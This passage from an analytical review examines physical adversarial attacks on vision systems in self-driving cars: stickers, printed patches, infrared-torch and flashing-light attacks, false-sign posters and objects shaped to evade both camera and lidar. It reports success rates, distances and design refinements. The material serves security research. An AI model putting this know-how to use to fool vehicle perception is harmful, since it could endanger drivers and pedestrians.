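In one experiment, researchers photographed stop signs from a car, altered the images with three standard attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO, a widely used detector, found 65 per cent of the unaltered signs and 29 per cent of those altered with a many-step gradient attack. At 1.5 metres, the attack made almost no difference, as YOLO found 28 per cent of the unaltered signs and 27 per cent of the altered ones.

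These results don't support the paper's title very well. All three attacks compute a pattern for a single image, so none of the patterns was designed to work at several distances. The detector also missed most of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so an attack could do little to lower its detection rate further. In a parallel test on a classifier, one attack became stronger with distance. The altered signs did 70 per cent as well as unaltered ones at half a metre but only 23 per cent as well at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues suggested that this attack's coarser pattern was easier for the camera to pick up from further away.

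They did ask the right question: whether anybody could construct a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be just a curiosity. Expectation over transformation was one answer, and Eykholt and colleagues gave another with real stop signs. They stuck black and white rectangles on a sign, arranged to look like graffiti, and a classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames from a moving car. Against a second classifier, stickers succeeded in 80 per cent of the stationary test conditions and 87.5 per cent of the frames.

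In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos of these signs, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Their explanation was that Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each image to the sign before passing it to the classifier. A car's network has to find the sign first, and detectors seldom draw an exact box around it. Close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas the pattern's position and size within a detector's box vary slightly each time. The classifiers' images were also only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had fewer pixels to change, and they included none of the sign's surroundings.

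This was a fair criticism of the road-sign experiment, but the test was not conclusive. Eykholt and colleagues had computed their stickers for two small classifiers, not for YOLO or Faster R-CNN, so the test showed only that these particular signs did not fool a different kind of network. Lu and colleagues acknowledged that detectors might not be immune, but said nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled one.

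Within two months, three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had fooled both detectors by computing patterns for the detectors themselves. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), included attacks with physical objects, although the attacks needed large changes. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also reported altered stop signs that fooled Faster R-CNN. According to the paper, a person would probably notice the alterations but still recognise the signs as stop signs. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), which extended the method of Eykholt and colleagues, described posters and stickers that made a detector overlook a stop sign, and other stickers that made it detect a stop sign where there was none.

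The sceptics were right that an attack's success against a classifier is little evidence that it will fool a detector. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* confirms that the earlier sign alterations were not enough and that the method needed further work. The sceptics were also right that cameras don't capture subtle patterns reliably enough for them to work. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of the field, says attacks on sign detectors are conspicuous partly because the changes must be large enough for a camera to capture and road signs are otherwise plain. But the sceptics were wrong to expect distance and angle to defeat every pattern. An attacker can overcome these effects by including them in the computation, at least against a network he has.

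### Size, distance and the target network

Physical attacks still depend heavily on the conditions. D'Urso and colleagues measured this on a small test car with a camera and on-board computer. They trained a detector on road signs pasted into backgrounds from that camera, with the lens distortion included. They then computed patches that resembled natural images, such as a peacock or a dog, and attached the printed patches to a stop sign. With the car and sign stationary, they recorded the detector's confidence for 15 seconds at each of five distances. For comparison, they tested plain white and black squares.

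The table below gives the results for the largest patches. The last three columns show the change in confidence, averaged over three positions on the sign.

| Distance | Confidence without patch | White square | Black square | Three computed patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 m | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.36 |
| 0.38 m | 0.71 | −0.24 | −0.26 | −0.29 to −0.31 |
| 0.45 m | 0.85 | −0.13 | −0.08 | −0.04 to −0.15 |
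| 0.60 m | 0.79 | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.04 to −0.11 |
| 0.90 m | 0.90 | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.00 to −0.01 |

At the shortest distance, the computed patches lowered the confidence to between 0.42 and 0.46, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would have missed the sign, but one with a threshold of 0.4 would not. A blank square lowered the confidence nearly as much, so most of the effect came from covering part of the sign. At 0.60 metres, the black square lowered the confidence more than any of the computed patches.

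Even the strongest result needed an unusually close view. At 0.30 metres, the large patch filled about 14 per cent of the camera's image. An entire stop sign 10 metres from the camera in the earlier example of a full-size car would fill about 0.3 per cent of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image. The requirement that the patches look natural may also have weakened them. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small, natural-looking patches are a poor way to hide a sign, but weaker evidence about garish patterns that cover the whole sign.

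It also shows why a test needs a blank patch for comparison. Without the white and black squares, a reader could have credited the whole drop in confidence to the computed pattern, although a plain piece of cardboard would have caused much of it.

The attacker's knowledge of the network also matters. D'Urso and colleagues had an advantage over an outsider because they computed their patches on a larger version of the car's detector and had trained both versions on the same data. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, a conference paper from February 2026, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues measured more directly how well patterns transfer between networks. They computed patterns for one of four sign classifiers and tried them on the other three. A pattern caused a wrong label in 95 to 98 per cent of cases on its intended network and in 56 to 77 per cent on the others.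 When patterns were transferred between two detectors trained on different collections of images, the success rate was about 93 per cent.

These rates are well above the 33 per cent ceiling that Raff and colleagues cite for attacks with imperfect knowledge, so keeping a network secret protects it less than that figure suggests. But Zimmer and colleagues obtained them in simulation, in near-darkness that suited the attack and with patterns that could cover the whole sign. The four classifiers had also learned from the same German road signs. A car maker's network, trained on the company's own recordings, probably has less in common with an attacker's substitute than these classifiers had with one another. None of these experiments measured transfer to such a network.

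The choice of camera seems to matter less. Zimmer and colleagues prepared ten patterns for one camera and tried them on a second with a different sensor, and nine still worked. This was a single indoor test with two cameras, but it suggests that an attacker doesn't need the same camera model as the car's.

### Light instead of print

An attacker can also leave the object untouched. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker with small dots that goes on the camera lens and alters the camera's view of everything, but somebody has to reach the camera to apply it. An attacker who projects light doesn't have to touch the sign or the camera, and can switch the attack off without leaving a trace. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* lists an early technique of this kind against self-driving vehicles, called Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations. Zimmer and colleagues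 point out that passers-by can easily notice a projection in visible light.

Their own attack uses infrared light, which many camera sensors detect but people can't see. They shine an infrared torch at a road sign through a transparent film printed with a pattern. The light changes the sign's colours in the camera image except where the print blocks it, but a driver sees an ordinary sign. The equipment costs less than 50 dollars, compared with thousands for earlier attacks with infrared lasers and tens of thousands for an infrared projector. Setup takes less than a minute.

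Zimmer and colleagues prepared ten patterns for each of five aims, such as turning a speed limit into a lower one or hiding the sign. All of them worked in the basic indoor test, and 80 to 100 per cent worked in a car park. In most positions between 4 and 9 metres from the sign, the success rate was at least 90 per cent. When they drove past at 10 and 30 kilometres an hour, starting from 30 metres away, the attack succeeded in about 80 to 99 per cent of the video frames. But they had cropped these frames, so the objection Lu and colleagues raised in 2017 applies again, at least to the tests on classifiers.

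The attack fails in bright daylight. The physical tests used light of up to about 1,100 lux, typical of a heavily overcast day, whereas direct sunlight reaches tens of thousands. In simulation, the success rate for getting German speed limits misread as the lowest one fell from 96 per cent in near-darkness to 41 per cent at 4,000 lux and 5 per cent at 5,000. Somebody also has to place the torch close to the sign and align it by hand.

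The camera must also lack an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues say that many car makers leave the filter out because it impairs vision in poor light. They notified Mercedes, Mobileye and Tesla, among others, but tested only public networks and two commercial cameras, so it is unknown whether any of these companies' cars would misread the sign.

Pulsed light acts on the camera rather than the network. Many cameras use high dynamic range, a technique that merges several images taken with different exposure times to keep detail in both bright and dark areas. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) aimed a flashing torch at such cameras. The flashes reach some exposures more than others, and because the merging software assumes steady light, the merged image can be too dark, too bright or partly obscured. The attacker needs a clear line of sight but no knowledge of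 the network or the merging software.

The cameras reacted very differently. On the Wyze Battery Cam Pro, a home security camera, 33.7 per cent of the frames under a flashing light were at least 80 per cent darker than under a steady light of the same strength. This figure overstates the effect because the steady torch lit up a dark room. The median brightness was 68.2 with the steady light, 9.0 with the flashing light and 11.2 with no torch, so the flashes made the image only slightly darker than it was without a torch.

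The Wyze camera did respond as if the scene were too dark. In all ten trials it switched on its spotlight or infrared lamp, which it never did under steady or irregularly flashing light. This response would do little to help a burglar. Other cameras mostly produced brighter images or lost contrast in places. In one camera that doesn't merge exposures, 27 per cent of frames also darkened considerably, so merging can't be the only cause of darkening.

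The effect weakened quickly with distance and under ordinary lighting. On an iPhone, the change in brightness fell from 61 units at 2 metres to 13 at 8 metres, and it almost disappeared with the room lights on. In simulated daylight, it stayed below about 8 per cent even at the closest range.

Domeke and colleagues also tried the torch on a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a parked car. With the torch three metres straight ahead, the part of the image that showed a traffic cone darkened by at least half in 23 per cent of the frames. A pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter instead, with glare around them. Without the flashes, the display had shown a blocked path. With them, it showed neither that nor a planned path. Domeke and colleagues do not claim that the software failed to detect anything or would have steered wrongly. It would also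 be very hard to keep a torch three metres in front of a moving car for long.

### How much of the first premise is left

Researchers have fooled classifiers and detectors with physical patterns, sometimes outdoors and from moving vehicles, so the premise is false as a general claim. Van Ranst's remark that rotation and changes of scale could defeat the KU Leuven patch was fair, but an attacker can compute a pattern that accounts for those changes.

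A printed pattern works within a limited range of distances, angles and light, and usually less well on a network the attacker doesn't have. Distance is probably the most important limit for a car. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 32 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, so it has to recognise a stop sign from at least that far away. A pattern that starts to work at 9 metres comes too late if the car has already detected the sign and begun to brake.

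A fixed surveillance camera is easier to fool in one respect, because the pattern has to work from fewer views. The camera's height and direction stay the same, and anyone who visits the site can see how it is lit. Fooling it is harder when the pattern is printed on clothing, which folds as the wearer walks.

A developer who relies on the narrower claim can't establish it by testing with somebody else's pattern, as the tests of October 2017 showed. The right test uses a pattern computed for the developer's own network and camera, at the distances where the system has to decide. Even then, a success rate of 85 per cent at the level of one component would not show whether the car stops.

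## From a missed road sign to a wrong manoeuvre

The second premise in the argument for deployment is that the rest of the system compensates for a network's errors. Researchers often test this premise with stop signs because the wrong manoeuvre, driving past the stop line, is easy to define. Whether that happens depends largely on the tracker and on how far from the line the car has to start braking.

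### How a tracker treats missed detections

A tracker adds an object once the detector has found it in H images in a row, and drops it once the detector has missed it in R images in a row. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists the settings of several systems. Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, uses H = 4 and R = 6. The open-source system Autoware uses 3 and 5, and a tracker from a research paper uses 4 and 40. At 20 images a second, six misses take 0.3 seconds and 40 take two seconds.

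Such thresholds make it easier for a tracker to add a sign than to drop it. Suppose a detector misses a sign in half of all images, at random. With Apollo's settings, the tracker adds the sign after 30 images on average, or 1.5 seconds at 20 images a second. It then drops the sign after six misses in a row, which takes 126 images on average, or more than six seconds.

An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore prevent the first few detections in a row or cause a long series of misses later, and must succeed before the car reaches its braking distance from the stop line. A car that slows at a constant rate a from a speed v needs v²/(2a) to stop. At 35 mph, or 56 kilometres an hour, that is about 20 metres if the car brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, and 36 metres if it brakes more gently, at 3.4. The car can stop in time if the tracker already holds the sign at that distance,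 but if the tracker first adds the sign at 10 metres, the detection is too late even though it is correct.

Failing to detect the sign matters much less once the car has begun to brake. The car might speed up again if it lost the sign while braking, but most attacks on stop signs are weak at close range, where the sign is large in the image.

### Stop signs in a simulated car

Wang and colleagues noticed that published studies of attacks on sign detectors had measured success only on the detector itself. To find out what a whole car would do, they took four public detectors and chose the most effective published attack on each. One attack was the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, and the others dated from 2019 and 2022.

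Wang and colleagues printed the altered signs at full size and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They moved the camera along the direction of travel because a car passes a sign at the roadside, whereas earlier researchers had moved it straight towards the sign. They divided the approach into nine stretches and measured how often each detector found the sign in each stretch, using at least 400 images for each measurement.

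A driving simulator then used these rates. If a detector had missed the printed sign in 60 per cent of the images at a given distance, the simulator discarded a random 60 per cent of the detections at that distance. The remaining detections went to a tracker, Apollo's planner and a speed controller of the kind used in OpenPilot. The simulated car approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

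None of the attacks made the car pass the stop line at speeds where it reliably stopped for an unaltered sign, even though the detectors had missed the altered signs in 5.2 to 71.2 per cent of images, or about 45 per cent on average.

The figure of 71.2 per cent for the stickers against the detector YOLOv2 overstates their effect. It is an average over the nine stretches, and YOLOv2 never found the unaltered sign in the five stretches beyond 20 metres. Averaged in the same way, it missed the unaltered sign about 66 per cent of the time, so the stickers added only about five percentage points. Between 10 and 15 metres, YOLOv2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one, in 76 per cent of images compared with 71 per cent.

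Another detector, YOLOv3, could detect signs from further away. The attack did affect it, but too little to make the tracker lose the sign before the car had to brake. At 30 mph the simulated car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 detected the unaltered sign in every image and the sign altered with the 2019 attack in 90.4 per cent of images.

The set-up favoured the car because the simulator discarded detections at random, which scattered the misses. On a real approach, misses tend to come in series, which is harder for a tracker to handle. The experiment did, however, capture how misses vary from one stretch of road to another.

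The car also braked hard. Its stopping distances of 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph correspond to a deceleration of about 6 metres per second squared, far more than passengers would expect at an ordinary stop sign. Wang and colleagues repeated the test at 35 mph with gentler braking of 3.4 metres per second squared, using the 2022 attack against YOLOv5. The attack had caused no violations under hard braking, but now it caused them in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with Autoware's. The published average implies about 40 per cent for the tracker that waits for 40 misses.

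The original attacks failed against a car that would brake hard when it recognised a sign late. A car maker who relies on this result has to make sure that its planner brakes this way.

### Attacks designed around the braking distance

Wang and colleagues then asked why the attacks had failed and made two changes to the simulated views that an attacker uses to compute the pattern in expectation over transformation.

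Earlier attacks drew every size of the sign in the image equally often. A car does not see all sizes equally often. If a sign of width L is at distance D from a camera with focal length f, its width in the image is s = Lf/D. Suppose the car starts at distance D₀, drives at a steady speed v and records η images a second. By the time the sign has grown to size s, the car has recorded

F(s) = (η/v) · (D₀ − Lf/s)

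images. The derivative of F shows how many images fall on each size:

dF/ds = ηLf/(v · s²)

The frequency of a size is therefore inversely proportional to the square of the size, so a width of 30 pixels is four times as common as one of 60. This is because a distant sign grows slowly in the image as the car approaches. Between 40 and 35 metres it becomes only a seventh wider, but between 10 and 5 metres it doubles in width, and the car takes equally long to cover both stretches. The first change was to sample sizes in these proportions.

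The second change was to leave out views that could not affect the outcome. The attacker can ignore distances at which the detector would miss even an unaltered sign, as well as everything within the braking distance. In a separate simulation with YOLOv2, covering too wide a range of sign sizes weakened the attack at the distances that mattered. A pattern computed for widths of 30 to 416 pixels hid the sign almost perfectly at 4 to 5 metres, where hiding it no longer mattered, but in at most 6 per cent of images between 5 and 20 metres. A pattern computed only for widths of 30 to 100 pixels lost that success at 4 to 5 metres but hid the sign in 37 to 81 per cent of images between 5 and 20 metres, depending on the distance.

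Together, the two changes raised average component-level success in the range that mattered from about 31 to about 69 per cent. The table gives the resulting share of runs in which the simulated car passed the stop line. The original attacks had caused no violations in any of these combinations.

| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
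| YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

Wang and colleagues counted only combinations in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign, and dashes mark the ones they left out. The two changes together raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average. The realistic sizes alone raised it by 20 points, and the restricted range alone by 28.

A moderate increase in the detector's error rate had such a large effect because of the tracker's thresholds. At 35 mph, the tracker had to add the sign by the time the car was 20 metres away, and four detections in a row are enough for Apollo's tracker to do so. Between 20 and 25 metres, the original attack on YOLOv5 let 88 per cent of detections through. If misses were random, the chance of detecting the sign in any four consecutive images was 60 per cent. The redesigned attack let 6.6 per cent through, which reduced that chance to about one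 in 50,000.

Slow driving protected the car because at 25 mph it could stop within about 10 metres, and the redesigned attack on YOLOv5 hid the sign in only 4 per cent of images from 10 to 15 metres away. At that speed the attack caused no violations until Wang and colleagues added a penalty for roughness, after which it caused them in only one in ten runs.

### A pedestrian in a patterned shirt

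The original attacks had no effect on the whole car in the stop-sign tests. Wang and colleagues also tested an adversarial T-shirt, a published pattern that hides its wearer from a detector, and counted how often the simulated car hit the pedestrian. The original pattern did cause collisions, in about 47 per cent of runs averaged over three detectors and the same three speeds. The redesigned pattern raised this to about 82 per cent.

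Speed again made a great difference. With the original shirt and YOLOv2, the car hit the pedestrian in 20 per cent of runs at 25 mph and in every run at 30 and 35 mph. The shirt happened to work best at the distances that mattered most, hiding the wearer from YOLOv2 in 86 per cent of images between 15 and 20 metres and in 96 per cent between 20 and 25 metres. Between 10 and 15 metres, where a car at 25 mph can still stop, it hid the wearer in only 31 per cent of images.

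This is the most worrying result in the paper, but it is weaker evidence than the stop-sign test. Wang and colleagues added the pattern digitally to recorded video instead of filming someone wearing the shirt, so printing, folds in the cloth and the camera could not degrade it. The paper compares the collision rates for the two patterns with each other, not with the rate for a plain shirt, so they may include pedestrians the detector would have missed anyway. The simulated car also relied on its camera alone, whereas many driverless vehicles also have lidar.

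The attacks on signs and pedestrians were all white-box, computed for the detector that the simulated car used. Wang and colleagues said it was unclear whether the attacks would work on real vehicles.

### Tests on production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on four production models, which the paper calls C1 to C4. The researchers tried 30 combinations, with three drives for each. The attack had no effect in 28 of them. In the other two, it kept C2 from detecting a stop sign on all three drives.

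Three runs are too few to judge any single combination, since an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. Together, though, the 84 failed runs are good evidence that these attacks seldom work on production cars. The two successes are evidence that a published attack can hide a stop sign from a production car it was not developed for.

The researchers judged success by the sign display the driver sees. They did not test whether a car would have driven past a stop line. Hiding the sign removes only a reminder if the car displays signs and leaves the stopping to the driver, but the same failure could be dangerous in a car that brakes for stop signs by itself.

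They also drove at only 5 mph, in sunshine, and tried only hiding attacks. At that speed a car can stop in less than a metre, so even a sign it recognises from 5 metres away appears on the display in time. At 35 mph, recognising the sign from that distance would be about 15 metres too late. An attack that only delays recognition can therefore fail in such a test and still be dangerous on the road. However, driving slowly in good light gives the camera a sharp view of the pattern, which should help the attacker.

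### Cars that remember signs

A possible reason for the many failures is spatial memorization, a design in which a vehicle keeps a detected sign in memory until it has driven past the sign, even if it misses the sign in later frames. C2, C3 and C4 had this design. A tracker with the thresholds described above instead drops a sign after a certain number of misses, which may take a fraction of a second.

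This makes hiding attacks harder, since the attacker has to prevent recognition during the entire approach, and appearing attacks easier, since a single recognition of a false sign is enough. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* introduces two metrics that account for this, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks.

In a simplified form, one can derive both by dividing the approach into n segments. Let aᵢ be the probability that a hiding attack keeps the sign unrecognised throughout segment i. The attack succeeds only if it succeeds in every segment. If the segments are independent, the probabilities multiply:

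SysHA = a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ

For an appearing attack, let bᵢ be the probability that the car recognises the false sign at least once in segment i. The attack fails only if it fails in every segment, which has the probability (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)…(1 − bₙ). In all other cases it succeeds:

SysAA = 1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)…(1 − bₙ)

Suppose a car remembers signs across five segments, and each attack has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding in each segment. The hiding attack must succeed in all five, so it works on the car in 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent, of approaches. The appearing attack needs to succeed in only one, so it works in 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 per cent, of approaches, about three times as often.

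Treating the segments as independent is a strong assumption, because a pattern that fools a car's network at 25 metres is more likely than usual to fool it at 20 metres too. At the extreme, if each approach either succeeded in all five segments or failed in all five, both kinds of attack would work 80 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably between 33 and 80 per cent for hiding, and between 80 and 99.97 per cent for appearing.

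Speed also matters, because a faster car gives the network fewer images in which to detect the sign. A car that drives at speed v and records an image every t seconds takes m = d/(vt) images over a distance d. At 20 images a second, it takes about 45 images over 5 metres at 5 mph but only six at 35 mph. If a hiding attack worked in 99 per cent of images, independently, it would hide the sign throughout those 5 metres in 64 per cent of approaches at 5 mph and 94 per cent at 35 mph. Neighbouring images are not independent, so the true difference is smaller, but the attack would still succeed more often at the higher speed. The slow tests on production cars therefore probably made hiding attacks look somewhat weaker than they would be in traffic.

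SysHA also has to be interpreted alongside the braking distance. The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 never hid the sign between 5 and 10 metres, so its SysHA over the whole approach would be zero, since a car with a memory would eventually recognise the sign. But in the simulation at 35 mph, the same attack made the car pass the stop line in every run. SysHA for a hidden stop sign should therefore include only the segments before the car has to brake, while for a speed limit the whole approach counts because late recognition is still useful.

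Memorization can't fully explain the production-car results. C1 lacked it but still resisted the attacks, while C2 had it and was the only car that failed. Four cars are too few to establish a pattern, but if memorization alone determined resistance, one would expect the opposite results in these two cars.

Poor transfer between networks is another likely reason. In the simulation study, Wang and colleagues tested a pattern supplied by the designers of the 2019 attack against Faster R-CNN, the type of detector it targets. The pattern hid the sign in only 5.2 per cent of images. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was because their pre-trained copy of the network differed from the original. A production car's network is likely to differ from a public one by much more.

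### False signs on production cars

If the formulas are right, appearing attacks should work much better against production cars than hiding attacks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested an appearing attack on cars of two leading brands. They took a network that generates pictures from written descriptions and steered it towards pictures that a sign detector mistakes for a particular sign but that look to people like a logo or street art.

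The researchers printed the pictures as posters, which measured 60 by 60 centimetres in the outdoor tests. An attacker can hang such a poster anywhere without touching a real sign. One of the cars did not recognise stop signs, so the main test used a false 5 km/h speed limit. A further test used a false "children crossing" sign. Each car drove past ten times per scenario, with the poster either in front of it or at the side of the road. After each pass, the researchers drove away from the site to clear the car's memory. A person in the back seat watched the displays and noted whether the false sign appeared.

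It appeared in 97 per cent of passes, although Ma and colleagues had no access to either car's network. The hiding attacks, by contrast, succeeded in only six of 90 runs. The two experiments used different cars, signs and methods, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of memorization alone. Better transfer probably explains a good part of it. In a digital test with false stop signs, the 2019 attack fooled the detector it was computed for in 98.6 per cent of cases, but six of the seven others in less than 7 per cent. The new attack, computed for YOLOv5, succeeded in 78 to 100 per cent of cases on seven of the eight detectors and in 42 per cent on the last.

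Outdoors, the false stop sign fooled a detector in 85 per cent of images in sunshine, 75 per cent under cloud and 48 per cent at night. Ma and colleagues point out that a car with spatial memorization could still be fooled on every approach at night, since it needs to recognise the sign only once. This follows from the appearing formula, but they tested the production cars only on a sunny afternoon.

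The production-car result again shows only what the car displayed, not how it drove. Ma and colleagues tested driving in simulation. The simulated car stopped for the new false stop sign in all ten runs but never for the older attacks, because it recognised the older signs only when it was too close for them to influence its decision. In a comparison using printed signs, YOLOv3 recognised the new sign from as far as 30 metres and the 2019 one from about 15. Recognition distance therefore matters for false signs as it does for hidden ones, even though one recognition can be enough to put a false sign into memory.

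Drivers would often not know why their car had slowed down. When Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether an image contained a real sign, 21 per cent said yes for the new false signs, compared with 90 per cent for genuine ones. But only 41 per cent thought the false signs were likely to appear in daily life, so they were more conspicuous than ordinary advertisements.

### How much evidence there is from whole vehicles

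Tests of this kind remain rare. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the literature from 2017 to 2024 and got 9,748 results. After excluding papers for reasons such as testing only a network, they had 21 left, 18 on cars and three on drones. They also excluded some papers that claimed a real-world test, because the researchers had only filmed road signs with a camera mounted on a car.

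Most of the 21 papers used a simulator, and all but four assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the network. In one of those four, Nassi and others projected pictures of people and road signs onto roads and flat surfaces to make driver-assistance systems react to them. Almost none of the 21 attacks required inside knowledge of the rest of the car, such as the source code of its planner, so keeping that code secret gives a manufacturer little protection.

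The collection cannot show how often the rest of a car compensates for an error, because its compilers looked for attacks that make the whole vehicle fail, and researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues themselves noticed that hardly anyone had investigated why some attacks on a network never affect how the vehicle behaves. Wang and colleagues' work on braking distance is an exception.

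Seven of the papers attacked end-to-end systems. The reasoning about trackers doesn't apply to these, because a single network does the work of all the stages. *AD$^2$* (2026) found in simulation that such systems drove worse even when an attack disturbed only some of the images. This suggests that an end-to-end system may not ignore occasional errors as a tracker does. The paper tested digital changes to the images and interference with the camera signal, so it does not show that a printed pattern would have the same effect.

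### The driver as the last check

In a level 2 car, a stop sign that the network misses is the easiest failure for an attentive driver to catch, because a person can usually still read the sign well before the car has to brake.

A driver who waits for the car to act has far less time. Suppose that at 35 mph the car normally begins to brake gently 36 metres before the line. If it doesn't, the driver can still stop in time by braking hard, but only until the car is about 20 metres from the line. The car covers the 16 metres in between in one second, during which the driver has to notice that it is not slowing down, understand that it should be, and press the brake.

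If a false sign makes the car brake, the driver can feel it and override it. But Ma and colleagues warn that a sudden slowdown on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision. The driver behind has no warning that a poster is about to make the car ahead brake.

Attacks on steering can leave even an attentive driver too little time to react. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research by Sato and others in which patterns on the road surface made a lane-centring system steer out of its lane before a driver could react. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, the patterns resembled dirty road markings, so a driver who saw them would have had little reason to take hold of the wheel in advance.

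A driverless taxi has no driver to brake when it misses a stop sign. Its remote staff can't step in either, because missing the sign doesn't trigger a request for their help. If the cameras don't detect the sign while there is still room to brake, the taxi can stop in time only if another source, such as a stored map, shows the junction.

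## Extra sensors, stored maps and driving models that read text

Besides cameras, a car can use lidar and radar, which measure the same scene in different ways, and a stored map, which can show a junction before any sensor detects it. Each of these gives an attacker more to defeat, but each can also be attacked. Some newer driving models can read text, which gives them a weakness that older detectors lack.

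### Two sensors and one object

Engineers widely regard sensor fusion as a defence, since an attacker who fools the camera must still fool the lidar. This view assumes that at least one sensor gives the right answer at any moment, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*.

A small calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose a patterned shirt makes the camera network miss a pedestrian on 80 per cent of approaches, the lidar misses pedestrians on 1 per cent, and the car brakes if either sensor detects somebody. If the two failures are independent, their probabilities multiply:

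P(both miss) = 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008

The car would then overlook the pedestrian on 0.8 per cent of approaches instead of 80. When the failures are not independent, the general formula applies:

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) · P(lidar misses, given that the camera misses)

The colours of a shirt hardly affect a lidar, so the second factor stays near 1 per cent. But if an attacker finds an object that the lidar misses in 90 per cent of the cases where the camera misses it, the product rises to 72 per cent and the second sensor adds little protection.

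The benefit also depends on how the car combines the sensors, and no simple rule protects equally well against attacks that hide real objects and attacks that make false ones appear. Suppose a pattern makes the camera detect a false obstacle on half of all approaches and the lidar on 1 per cent. A car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle would brake needlessly on 50.5 per cent of approaches. A car that brakes only when both do would brake needlessly on just 0.5 per cent, but it would miss the pedestrian in the patterned shirt about 80 per cent of the time.

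Cao and colleagues looked for a single object that neither sensor would detect. They changed the object's shape rather than adding a sticker, because shape affects both the camera image and the laser reflections. They started with a computer model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. A program simulated how the object would appear to both sensors, then shifted points on its surface by up to 2 centimetres in each direction until both networks missed it. This was a white-box attack on networks from Apollo and Autoware.

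They inserted the objects into 100 recorded road scenes, seven metres ahead of the car, which they give as the braking distance at 25 mph. They counted an attack as successful only if both the lidar network and the camera network missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have detected it. The altered cone and a bench succeeded in every scene, and a toy car in 91 to 97 per cent. Random dents of similar size in the cone succeeded in only 8 per cent, so the attack depended on the computed shape rather than on damage alone.

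An object computed for one pair of networks also worked on other pairs about 75 per cent of the time. This figure probably overstates how well the attack transfers to new networks. The four pairs combined two lidar networks with two camera networks, so in most of these tests the new pair shared one network with the original pair.

Evidence from physical tests is more limited. On a road, a network using a car's lidar data detected a 3D-printed cube in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box. The researchers then lost access to the car and tested both sensors together on a miniature road. Both networks missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system detected an ordinary cone at 19 of them. These positions corresponded to only 3 to 3.5 metres at full size.

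In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one. A light plastic cone would do little damage, so the danger depends on the attacker making it heavy or placing something harmful behind it. The experiments disprove the assumption that at least one sensor will always be right, but they don't show how often an outsider could defeat both sensors on a production car.

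Adding a third kind of sensor does not guarantee that the system can't be fooled. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues designed a type of object that interferes with lidar, camera and radar at once. Two small objects of this type were enough to keep another vehicle hidden from the perception system of a real test vehicle.

### When an attacker needs only one sensor

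Apollo and Autoware combine camera and lidar results by fixed rules. One network processes the camera image, another processes the lidar data, and ordinary software compares their results. Other systems pass both kinds of data to a network that learns from examples how to combine them. Such a network may be more accurate, but nothing guarantees that it will rely on the lidar when the camera is wrong.

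*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes a patch that hides a vehicle from a camera-lidar fusion model by altering only the camera image, although lidar is usually more important for locating objects in three dimensions. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, reports that altered lidar data also fooled a fusion model when the camera image was unchanged.

Combining lidar with cameras still helps on average. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) found that when an attacker altered the images, models with lidar lost less of their performance than camera-only models. This doesn't guarantee that lidar data will correct the error caused by a patch in any particular case.

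Adding lidar to a car also gives attackers another sensor to target. Earlier attacks used special equipment to fire laser pulses at the sensor. A much simpler method uses a mirror to redirect the lidar's own pulses, which can make the sensor register points where there is nothing. *MirrorGuard* (2026) presents software that removes these phantom points and is, as far as its developers know, the first defence of its kind.

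### Cars that rely on cameras

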